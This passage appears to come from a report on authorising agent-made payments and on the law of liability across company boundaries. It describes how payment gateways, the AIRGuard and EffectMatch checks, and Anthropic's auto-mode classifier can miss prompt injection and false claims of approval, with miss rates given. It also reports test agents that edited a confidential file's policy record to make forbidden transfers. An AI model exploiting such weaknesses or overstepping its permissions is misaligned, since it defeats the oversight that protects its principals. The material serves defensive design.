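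2. Find a grant that covers it.
3. Confirm that whoever issued the grant was entitled to make it.
4. Confirm that the grant is still valid. It must not have expired, nobody may have withdrawn it, and earlier payments must not have used it up.
5. Compare the action with what the principal asked for.
6. Allow the action, ask someone, or refuse.

| | A's invoice, €4,200 | Deposit to A, €1,900 | €9,400 to a new account |
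|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Payment agent's token | Same token | None |
| Issuer entitled? | Yes, the clerk may order up to €5,000 | Yes | – |
| Still valid? | Yes | Yes, €2,000 is left | – |
| Asked for? | Yes | No, it isn't one of this week's invoices | – |
| Decision | Allow | Ask the clerk | Refuse |

The gateway should take the details in step 1 from the payment call itself, not from the agent's account of it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly reported that policy allowed an action, then mistyped the reference of the target record. The surrounding software compared the two references and rejected the action.

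Ordinary code can do steps 2 to 4. Step 5 may need a model or a person if the request is in ordinary language. A model used for step 5 should be able to stop a payment but never to authorize one that lacks a grant.

The gateway also needs a history of earlier payments, or it will miss a €9,400 bill that an agent has split into two payments of €4,700. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested a similar problem with confidential records divided among several agents. A check that looked at each piece separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden disclosures, while one that looked at all the pieces together allowed none. Both allowed the same 459 of 480 permitted disclosures. The test doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had divided the records so that no single piece would look forbidden.

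### Why an early check goes out of date

If the company runs the procedure only once, when the clerk makes her request, the agents could miss a later change, such as the company blocking supplier B or the controller withdrawing an approval. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the general problem, known as time-of-check to time-of-use, in which an agent checks something and then acts on a stale copy after the original has changed. One of the remedies in *Mind the Gap* (2025) is to find pairs of tool calls where the second relies on the first, and merge them into one tool. A merged payment tool would look up the account on file and pay it in a single operation.

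Zhang, Lyu and colleagues measured what happens when a policy changes before an agent acts. They ran 240 cases for each method, and the new policy allowed the action in 120 of them:

| Method | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the old copy of the policy | 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the policy again | 1 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then verify the version | 0 | 83 of 120 |

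Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the errors. The version check stopped the last one but also blocked 37 legitimate actions. That trade-off might be acceptable for a payment to a new account, but it seems too restrictive for routine invoices. In a separate test, agents had one chance to correct a proposal based on the old policy, and none of the corrected proposals passed. An agent whose permission has changed should therefore start again from the current policy.

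### AIRGuard's separate records of trust and authority

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, describe a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. It keeps one record of how far to trust each source of information, such as a verified code repository or an unknown web page. This record can include restrictions, for instance that a script may not use the network. A separate record holds authority:

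| Field | Meaning | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | Clerk |
| Subject | Who may use it | Payment agent |
| Scope | What it may be used on | Accounts on file for A, B and C |
| Lifetime | When it ends | Wednesday 12:00 |
| Allowed actions | What the subject may do | Pay |
| Default | What happens to anything not covered | Ask |

A web page or tool result can't be an issuer, however much AIRGuard trusts it as a source of facts.

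When the agent starts a new step, AIRGuard may give the step less authority than the task has, but never more. For a sensitive action, it also estimates the action's effects and their risk. If the estimated risk is high, AIRGuard can ask the user, run the action in isolation or block it. A low risk estimate can't authorise an action that the authority record doesn't cover. AIRGuard also keeps a history, so it can react to a suspicious sequence, such as reading a secret and then sending something over the network.

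As described, AIRGuard only partly carries out step 3 of the procedure. It checks that the issuer is a trusted kind of source, such as the user, but not that this particular user was entitled to make the grant. If the clerk herself ordered the €9,400 payment, AIRGuard could stop it only if the company's approval limits were added as a further policy.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two sets of tasks. DTAP-150 covers work in fields such as finance and law, and AgentTrap tests agents that use scripts and other add-ons from third parties. Each cell gives the rate without AIRGuard, then with it:

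| Model | DTAP-150: attacks that succeeded | DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed | AgentTrap: attacks that succeeded | AgentTrap: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |

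On DTAP-150, AIRGuard reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two earlier defences reduced it more, to between 42% and 60%. When the researchers put AIRGuard's rules in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing them, the model completed no fewer harmless tasks, but 17% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4% when the rules were enforced.

In AgentTrap, 17 attacks on the two GPT models succeeded despite AIRGuard, which had failed to classify the decisive action as risky in 11 of them. Narrower permissions might have stopped some of these, because AIRGuard can block an unauthorised action without classifying it as risky. AIRGuard also can't check tool activity it can't monitor, so a vendor's agent would need its own check.

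### What an approval should cover

An approval should cover one specific effect and apply only while the relevant circumstances stay the same. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system called EffectMatch that enforces this. In their example, a company approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the records and allows it to be used only once. If the company blocks the supplier a minute later, the approval no longer applies. If an agent crashes and tries again, it finds that the approval has already been used.

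EffectMatch also checks what the action did. For example, a database might automatically send a notification whenever an invoice is marked "paid", even though nobody approved the notification. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares the list with the approved effect. If they differ, it undoes the change. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct run finish and stopped every incorrect result the researchers tried. A bank transfer can't be made provisionally, so for payments EffectMatch can check the approval beforehand and, if the result is wrong or unknown, stop the agents from retrying or continuing.

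European payment law contains a similar rule for the last hop. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, which the UK has retained, requires the payer to see the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment must be specific to both. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, according to a European Banking Authority answer. Taken literally, the batch rule wouldn't stop the deposit, because paying €6,100 to A and only €100 to C would leave the total and the payees the same as for the three invoices.

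AI products often ask for broader approvals than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 commercial systems that pause for a person's approval, and reported that some designs ask for one decision on a batch of actions or a whole plan. This reduces interruptions, but someone who approves a plan to pay the week's invoices may not have seen any of them. It's safer to treat an approved plan as limited permission and still check each payment.

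### When an agent reports that the controller approved

Suppose the orchestrator tells the payment agent, "The controller has approved the €9,400 payment." The message is evidence that the controller approved something, but that may have been this payment, a March payment to the same supplier, or the amount before anyone mentioned a new account. The claim might also have come from an invoice on which someone had typed "approved by controller".

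The procedure deals with the report as follows:

1. The exact action is a payment of €9,400 to the new account.
2. The clerk's token doesn't cover it. The gateway looks for the controller's approval in a record that only the controller can write to, or somebody asks the controller through a channel the agents can't use.
3. The controller's €25,000 limit covers the amount, but not a change to the supplier's bank details.
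4. The approval must be for this invoice, and no earlier payment may have used it.
5. Say the controller saw the invoice amount and assumed the money would go to the account on file. The payment to the new account is then a different payment from the one the controller approved.
6. The gateway refuses it.

The company could still pay €9,400 to the account on file, using a new token issued on the controller's authority. The request to change accounts should go to whoever is responsible for verifying bank details at the company. If the old account may have closed, the payment should wait.

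If the agent asks the controller only "Did you approve this supplier's invoice?", the controller might truthfully say yes, and the agent might then pay a fraudster. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the original restriction word for word, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and the evidence, including any gaps. Here, the controller should see the clerk's request for payments "up to €5,000 each", the amount and full account number, and a statement that the account number came from the invoice and that nobody has verified it.

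The company should check a relayed approval more carefully when a mistake would cost more. For a €40 subscription renewal, the payment agent could accept the relayed approval and log it. For a €9,400 payment to an account on file, the gateway should look up the approval. A payment to a new account justifies calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

Looking up an approval works better than relying on an agent to notice a false claim of permission. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues added unverified claims of permission to the material agents passed along, the claims made little difference to which actions went ahead, because the system also had a trusted policy to follow. However, the system completed only 113 of 128 authorised actions.

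### How often people and automated checks make mistakes

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Auto mode replaces most of them with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its paid plans.

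The post announcing that change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. The table also includes Anthropic's earlier tests and an outside stress test, whose results come second-hand from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

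| Reviewer | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86.4% | – |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% | – |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Outside test, 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

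The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, auto mode caught 800 commands that a person let through, while people caught only 6 that auto mode missed, so it's hard to argue for asking people about every command.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The outside test used 128 constructed scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was. The miss rate in that test was much higher partly because auto mode never sends some actions to its classifier, such as edits to files within a project. But among the 160 actions of the kinds it does send, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. A company can't assume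 that either rate applies to its own payments and should test the check on cases like its own.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated a vague request, or approval of a similar earlier action, as permission for the new action. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. The company could avoid much of the problem by giving the gateway approvals that state an amount, an account and an invoice number for it to compare.

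The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or what its tools return. This stops text on a web page or the agent's own arguments from influencing it directly. But it also can't trace where a value came from, so in the supplier case it would need a source label to link the account number to the invoice.

Auto mode also checks a task when one agent hands it to another, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words. After the handover, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message.

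### Safeguards that trust an editable record

Looking up an approval helps only if the agents can't change the record. Abdullah X (2026) tested this with a simulated office task in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, the first paper from the POLIS research programme. A planning agent has a confidential file that it may not send to another organisation without approval or authorised redaction. It would score higher by using a specialist at the other organisation than one at its own. The agent can also edit or relabel the file, ask for approval, or refuse the task.

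The simulation keeps the original restriction and an editable record of what the current policy allows. In 96 of the scenarios, an ordinary change to the file could make the editable record show permission when the original restriction still applied. One guard checked the editable record. The other checked the original restriction and accepted only authorised changes to it:

| | Guard checks editable record | Guard checks original authority |
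|---|---|---|
| Forbidden transfers in the 96 scenarios | 22 | 0 |
| Runs with a blocked attempt, all 384 scenarios | 32 | 51 |
| Of those, later finished safely | 22 | 44 |
| Of those, later broke the rule | 8 | 0 |

Abdullah X built the weakness into the editable record, so the test measures how often models use it. DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of the 22 forbidden transfers, Mistral Small 4 made the other 4, and the two other models in the main test made none. The agents knew which record the guard checked, which may have made the weakness easier to find. Only the planning agent made decisions, so the test doesn't show what happens when several agents negotiate.

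A detailed prompt worked as well as the better guard. It told agents that editing a file doesn't remove the restriction on it, and they made no forbidden attempts in 384 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. But a prompt works only if the model obeys it, whereas the guard stopped the agent in 51 runs where it did try.

If the orchestrator in the supplier payment could tick the "approved" box in the invoice system, a tick alone would not show that the controller had approved the payment. The gateway should accept the tick only with evidence that the controller made it.

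In 44 of the 51 runs, the agent found a permitted way to finish after the guard checking the original authority had stopped it, which suggests that a block needn't end the task. Auto mode likewise tells an agent why it blocked an action and lets it try a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it brings in a person. A similar limit makes sense for payments too, since an agent that keeps trying may eventually find a request that passes.

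### Which actions are worth stopping

To avoid rewarding a check that refuses everything, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues pair each forbidden action with a permitted one and give the check a point only if it gets both right:

*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

*D* is 1 if the forbidden action went ahead, and *A* is 1 if the permitted one did. A company could test its gateway with, for example, two invoices that are identical except that one lists the account on file and the other lists a new one.

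Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how common and how expensive the attacks are. Let *p* be the share of requests that are attacks, *m* the fall in the attack success rate and *L* the loss from a successful attack. Let *f* be the extra share of harmless requests that fail and *c* the cost of dealing with each one. The check pays for itself if

*p* × *m* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on DTAP-150, AIRGuard reduced the rate of successful attacks by 6 percentage points, but it also reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks by 18 points. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the check pays for itself only if the loss from a successful attack, *L*, is more than about 3,000 times the cost of a stalled harmless task, *c*. If a stalled payment takes €5 of staff time to sort out, a successful attack would have to cost more than about €15,000, which is above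 the €12,000 limit on the clerk's whole request. The DTAP-150 tasks aren't supplier payments, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that routine payments to accounts on file should go through steps 2 to 4 in ordinary code, without a cautious model stopping them.

Requests to pay a new bank account are worth confirming by phone. Fraud is presumably much more common among them, and if a fraudulent one is accepted, payments for later invoices will also go to the fraudster until someone notices. There are few such requests, so calling about each one takes little time.

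People who are asked for approval too often stop reading the requests or turn them off. Anthropic reports that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks switched off. Users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have found more to disagree with in a plan, but the figures are also consistent with people paying more attention to a few substantial decisions.

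*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much harm they could do. Applied to the supplier payment, this might give:

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Draft a payment list | Allow and log |
| Pay an invoice within the clerk's limits, to the account on file | Ordinary code |
| Pay something that fits the token but isn't on the clerk's list | Ask the clerk, with the day's other questions |
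| Pay more than the clerk may approve | Confirm with the controller |
| Change a bank account or pay a new one | Hold until an authorised person has verified it |

Delay can also do harm, for example when a late payment holds up a shipment of medicine. If only the controller can release a payment, staff will look for a way around the check when the controller is on holiday, so the company should name a deputy with the same authority.

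## Who is bound, and who owes what, across company boundaries

A supplier sees only the orders, emails and payments that reach it, not the manufacturer's payment gateway, the clerk's €5,000 limit or the controller's approvals. If an order, email or payment goes beyond what anyone at the manufacturer allowed, a court may still hold the manufacturer to it. The law can therefore bind a principal who never gave permission, which seems to contradict the idea that an instruction isn't authorized just because its source is trusted.

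The rules come from the law of agency, which covers people and companies that act for others. A "legal agent" here is someone like an employee who places orders, not a program. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its summaries but don't have to.

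### Authority that the principal appears to give

A legal agent has *actual authority* for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed to them, that the principal wants it done. Someone has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes they may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal conveyed. The two differ in whose reasonable belief counts (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2024).

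Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer has ordered parts from supplier A for two years, in amounts up to €20,000, and the manufacturer has paid every bill. The manufacturer then lowers the buyer's limit to €5,000 and tells the buyer, but not supplier A. If the buyer then orders €9,400 of parts, the buyer does so without actual authority. But the two years of paid bills give supplier A good reason to think the buyer is allowed to place such orders, so the manufacturer probably has to pay.

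Under the Restatement, ending someone's actual authority doesn't by itself end their apparent authority, which lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that they have actual authority. Cancelling an employee's token protects the company's bank account, but if the company doesn't tell outsiders, it may still owe money on that employee's next order.

The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, rules out apparent agency that arises solely from the supposed agent's own acts. A stranger can't create authority just by signing an email "finance manager". The outsider must also have reasonably relied on the appearance and been harmed as a result. The manufacturer can create apparent authority carelessly, for example by giving someone a job title and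 access to its ordering system. It may also be liable for a loss if it knows that an outsider wrongly believes someone has authority and takes no reasonable steps to correct the belief.

The buyer was still not allowed to place the order. Legal agents have a duty to stay within their actual authority, so the manufacturer may be able to recover its loss from the buyer. The law treats the buyer's permission and the manufacturer's debt to supplier A as separate questions, and protects supplier A because it had no way to know about the new limit. The manufacturer has that limit on record, so apparent authority does not justify letting a payment through its own gateway.

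The Restatement also allows a legal agent to appoint a *subagent*, but only if the agent has authority to do so. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent owes duties to both. But many software vendors are probably not legal agents, because an agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A vendor that only sells a service owes mostly what its contract and any applicable statute require.

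A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards (*ratification*), which gives the act the same effect as if it had been authorised from the start. Conduct such as keeping and using the parts can be enough, but the principal has to know the important facts. If the controller approves a monthly report that lists "€9,400, supplier A" without knowing about the new account, the manufacturer hasn't ratified a payment to that account.

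Ratification also requires the right kind of relationship. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unlawful text-message advertisement. The plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the message, but the court held that they couldn't because the sender wasn't their agent.

### Software as its user's tool

A computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary, according to the textbook author Kleinberger (2011). It also can't pay damages or appear in court, as *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes. When the payment agent exceeds its limits, courts therefore look for a person or company behind it.

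In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. It calls a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. In Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) allows two companies' programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The manufacturer therefore can't escape an order just by showing that no employee saw it.

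Under the model law, the effect of a message that counts as the manufacturer's own still depends on the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. The drafters assumed that programs would do only what they were programmed to do, but they foresaw software that could learn, and expected courts to adapt. Suppose the manufacturer's ordering agent, instead of the human buyer, orders the €9,400 of parts. A court could reach the same result by asking how supplier A reasonably understood the order. A limit that appears only in the agent's prompt would then be no defence, because supplier A couldn't have read it.

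The model law also covers messages that change in transit. If two companies agree on a security procedure, such as a phone call, and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of a change that the procedure would have caught. A supplier and a customer who agree to confirm every new bank account by phone have therefore partly decided who pays if nobody calls. The model law doesn't govern the bank transfer itself, which falls under separate payment rules.

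Technical records of permission, such as an agent's settings or a signed payment mandate, are evidence of what the principal authorised, but they don't settle the question. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase fits the agent's settings for substitutes and spending, but the user says she never agreed to it, and the merchant has already delivered the toner. A court would have to decide what her instruction reasonably meant.

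Agency law also requires loyalty. A legal agent may not take a benefit from an outsider for steering the principal's business, or use the principal's confidential information for someone else. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that computer science has neglected loyalty and the outsiders who deal with an agent. If the vendor's agent favours invoices from companies that pay the vendor a commission, the program hasn't broken a duty, because it can't owe one. The vendor may not have broken one either, unless its contract forbids the practice.

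### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, doesn't rest on agency law. It was a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

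Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two addition errors made the damages $20 too low.)

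Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court. Air Canada also weakened its case by relying on its contract terms without producing them. The chatbot only gave wrong information. The ruling therefore supports making a company pay for careless statements by its software, but doesn't decide whether a company must honour a €9,400 order that its agent had no permission to place.

### Duties that follow data and services to subcontractors

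A flow-down duty is an obligation that a company must also impose on its own subcontractors. Three European laws use such duties, or something close to them. The GDPR covers personal data. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers technology used by banks and other financial firms. Article 25 of the AI Act covers what goes into high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

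| | GDPR, Article 28 | DORA | AI Act, Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes what | A processor handles data only as the data controller instructs | A technology vendor helps the financial firm keep its services secure and running | A supplier helps the provider of a high-risk system comply |
| What the contract must cover | Purpose, instructions, security, subcontractors, deletion, audit | Service, subcontracting, data locations, incident help, exit and, for critical functions, audit | Information, capabilities, technical access, other assistance |
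| Who stays liable | The first processor, to the data controller, for its subcontractors | The financial firm, for its own compliance | The provider, for the system's compliance |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 17 January 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under the GDPR, a *data controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* uses it on the data controller's behalf. The finance controller in the payment example is a different role. Invoices contain names, email addresses and sometimes a sole trader's bank details, so the manufacturer is a data controller and the reading agent's vendor is its processor. If the vendor sends the invoices to a company that runs a language model, that company is a sub-processor.

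The vendor needs the manufacturer's written permission before using the model company. The manufacturer can approve one named company or give general permission. If the permission is general, the vendor must tell the manufacturer about changes and give it a chance to object. The vendor's contract with the model company must then impose the same data protection duties in substance, though the wording may differ. If the model company breaks those duties, the vendor is fully liable to the manufacturer.

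In Opinion 22/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, concluded that data controllers, such as the manufacturer, must verify the guarantees of sub-processors as well as processors. This duty applies whatever the risk, but the risk affects how much checking is enough. For high-risk data, a controller may wish to see the subcontracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Opinion Processors and Guidelines Legitimate Interests* reports that the manufacturer should also have the name, address and contact person of every company in the chain ready at all times. Freshfields' *EDPB opinion accountability of controllers in data processing chains* adds that the record should describe what each sub-processor does and who is responsible for which part.

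These GDPR duties protect people's data, not the manufacturer's money. A limited company's account number usually isn't personal data, so a fraudulent payment to it may not breach any of them.

**DORA** applies to the bank in the payment example, but not to the manufacturer. If the bank uses a vendor's AI to screen payments, and the vendor runs it on another company's cloud, the bank is still fully responsible for complying with DORA. The bank's contract must state whether the vendor may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function, and on what conditions.

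A more detailed regulation followed in July 2025. It requires the bank to assess whether the vendor can choose and monitor its subcontractors properly, and the vendor to announce material changes early enough for the bank to object. If the vendor goes ahead despite an objection, the bank may end the contract. The European Commission removed a draft article on monitoring the chain of subcontractors because it exceeded the regulators' mandate under DORA. DORA doesn't create a contract between the manufacturer and the bank's vendors, so the manufacturer would still normally have to bring its claim against the bank.

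The current text of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. The article is already law, but its duties start in December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

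Paying invoices isn't on that list, so the supplier payment probably falls outside Article 25. But if the manufacturer adapts the reading agent to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

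The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaking these duties. The fines apply to "providers and operators", but the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a company that only supplies a component, so such a supplier may not face them. The fines go to the state and don't compensate customers for their losses.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by the Brussels research centre CERRE, objects that real AI supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. For example, Article 25 requires a written agreement with a tool's supplier, but an orchestrator that chooses a new tool for each task may have chosen that tool seconds earlier.

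### Guidance on agents from NIST and Singapore

Official guidance deals with agents more directly than these laws, but doesn't bind companies. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards and how to represent an agent that acts on someone's behalf.

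Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority advises companies to limit an agent's access before using it, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework also covers how to divide responsibility with vendors. It is voluntary, but companies are still responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do.

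Guidance from NIST or Singapore can also gain legal force if a customer writes it into a contract or a court uses it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The EDPB's opinion has more weight than either because it guides the authorities that enforce the GDPR, though a court may still read the law differently.

### Contract terms that keep a duty attached to an action

For the supplier payment, the manufacturer has to create most of these duties itself, by contract. Its contract with the vendor of the reading agent might include the following terms:

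| Term | Possible content | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Read the invoices and return agreed fields; give no payment instructions | Another clause lets the vendor use the data "to improve services" |
| Further delegation | No other company may handle an invoice without written consent | The agent picks an outside tool before anyone can ask |
| Equal duties | Subcontractors accept the same terms | A large model company offers only its standard terms |
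| Records | Keep a record that links each field to its source | The companies use different reference numbers, or a subcontractor deletes its records early |
| Notice of incidents | Report a suspected error within 24 hours | Each company waits for the one below it |
| Audit | The manufacturer may inspect the vendor and its subcontractors | The subcontractor never agreed to inspections |
| Liability | The vendor pays for its own and its subcontractors' breaches | A cap limits the payment, or the vendor goes bankrupt |

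The 24-hour deadline shows how terms can weaken along a chain even if everyone obeys them. Suppose a subcontractor's supplier discovers that it has changed some account numbers. It has a day to tell the subcontractor, which has a day to tell the vendor, which has a day to tell the manufacturer. The warning can take 72 hours without any company breaking its contract, and by then the money is probably gone. A better clause would require any company in the chain to alert the manufacturer directly.

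Liability caps often differ from one contract to the next. If the vendor owes the manufacturer up to €50,000 but can recover only €1,000 from its subcontractor, the vendor bears the difference. This gives it a reason to choose the subcontractor carefully, but it may also insist on a lower cap in its contract with the manufacturer.

The hardest gap to close is that the manufacturer has no contract with the last company in the chain. One solution is a clause that gives the manufacturer rights under the vendor's contract with its subcontractor. Under the EU's standard clauses for processors, for example, a data controller can end the sub-processor's contract and have personal data erased or returned if the processor disappears or becomes insolvent. A payment chain would need a similar clause for compensation, and a subcontractor with many customers may refuse it.

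A contract binds the companies that sign it, not their software. If a vendor may not hire another company without consent, it also has to block its agent from connecting to unapproved services, because such a connection could put the vendor in breach.

### Who pays for the €9,400

Suppose the payment agent has sent €9,400 to the wrong account and the money is gone. To work out who bears the loss, assume the following:

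- The manufacturer is the European subsidiary of a Minnesota company. Its contracts with the supplier and the vendor choose Minnesota law, and the court follows the Restatement.
- The bank received a genuine credential and owes nothing. (Payment law could change this.)
- The vendor must state when an account number comes from an invoice. Its liability stops at €3,000, except that the cap doesn't apply if it subcontracts without consent.

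**A thief takes over the supplier's mailbox.** The thief replaces the account number on a genuine invoice, and the reading agent reports the new number without its source. The manufacturer most likely still owes the supplier €9,400, because the thief wasn't the supplier's legal agent and the supplier did nothing to suggest that he was. The manufacturer could argue that the supplier protected its mailbox badly, and some American courts consider which side's carelessness allowed the fraud. But the manufacturer had the old account number on file and never called the supplier to check the change.

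The vendor broke its promise to state the source, so the manufacturer can claim up to €3,000. The vendor will reply that the manufacturer should have compared the account with its own records. If the manufacturer wins the full €3,000, it still loses €6,400.

This time the invoice arrives with the correct account number. But the vendor has been sending invoices to a text-recognition company without the manufacturer's consent, and an attacker there changes the number. The manufacturer still owes the supplier. The vendor is responsible for the company it hired, and its liability cap no longer applies. If the manufacturer can prove that the change caused the payment, it can claim all €9,400 from the vendor. The vendor can then pursue the text-recognition company, whose liability is capped at €1,000 in this example.

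| Final loss if these claims succeed | Hacked mailbox | Unapproved subcontractor |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | €6,400 | €0 |
| Vendor | €3,000 | €8,400 |
| Text-recognition company | – | €1,000 |
| Supplier | €0 | €0 |

If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer may bear the whole loss in the second case too. The manufacturer has no contract with the text-recognition company, and many American states restrict negligence claims between parties without a contract when the only harm is financial.

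A phone call could reverse the first result. Suppose the manufacturer had called the supplier on its old number, and the supplier's bookkeeper, fooled by the same thief, had confirmed the new account. The manufacturer would then have relied on the supplier's own statement. If the bookkeeper's job included confirming bank details, the payment would probably settle the debt and the supplier would bear the loss.

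### Who should bear the loss?

The legal rules do not fully settle who ought to pay. One view puts the loss on the *deployer*, the company that uses the agent, which is here the manufacturer. The manufacturer chose the agent, gave it a €100,000 credential and benefits from cheaper payments. It could have limited the damage by giving the agent a narrower credential. The Air Canada ruling fits this view because it held the airline responsible for the chatbot on its website.

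But a deployer may have little idea why a model acts as it does. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This is a reason to make developers share the loss, since one improvement to a model can protect all its users. However, a developer can't know the clerk's payment limit, and nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection. If developers had to pay for every successful attack, they would in effect insure every customer, including those that hand out credentials carelessly.

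A new EU product liability directive, which countries must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. This makes it easier for people to claim for injury or damage to their belongings, but the directive doesn't cover a company's lost €9,400.

Others would make *whoever controls the last step* bear the loss, since a check there can stop the payment whatever went wrong earlier. Comparing two account numbers takes almost no effort. But the last party can only check what it knows, and the bank doesn't know the clerk's limit. If the last party always bore the loss, the vendor would also have less reason to report where an account number came from.

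*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the Act's regulatory duties among companies by criteria that include control, foreseeability and benefit. The same criteria work fairly well for dividing losses. They suggest that the manufacturer should answer to outsiders, since it controls the credential and benefits from the payments. It should be able to recover from a vendor that broke a specific duty, at least where the vendor could foresee the harm. The last party should pay if it ignored a mismatch it could see.

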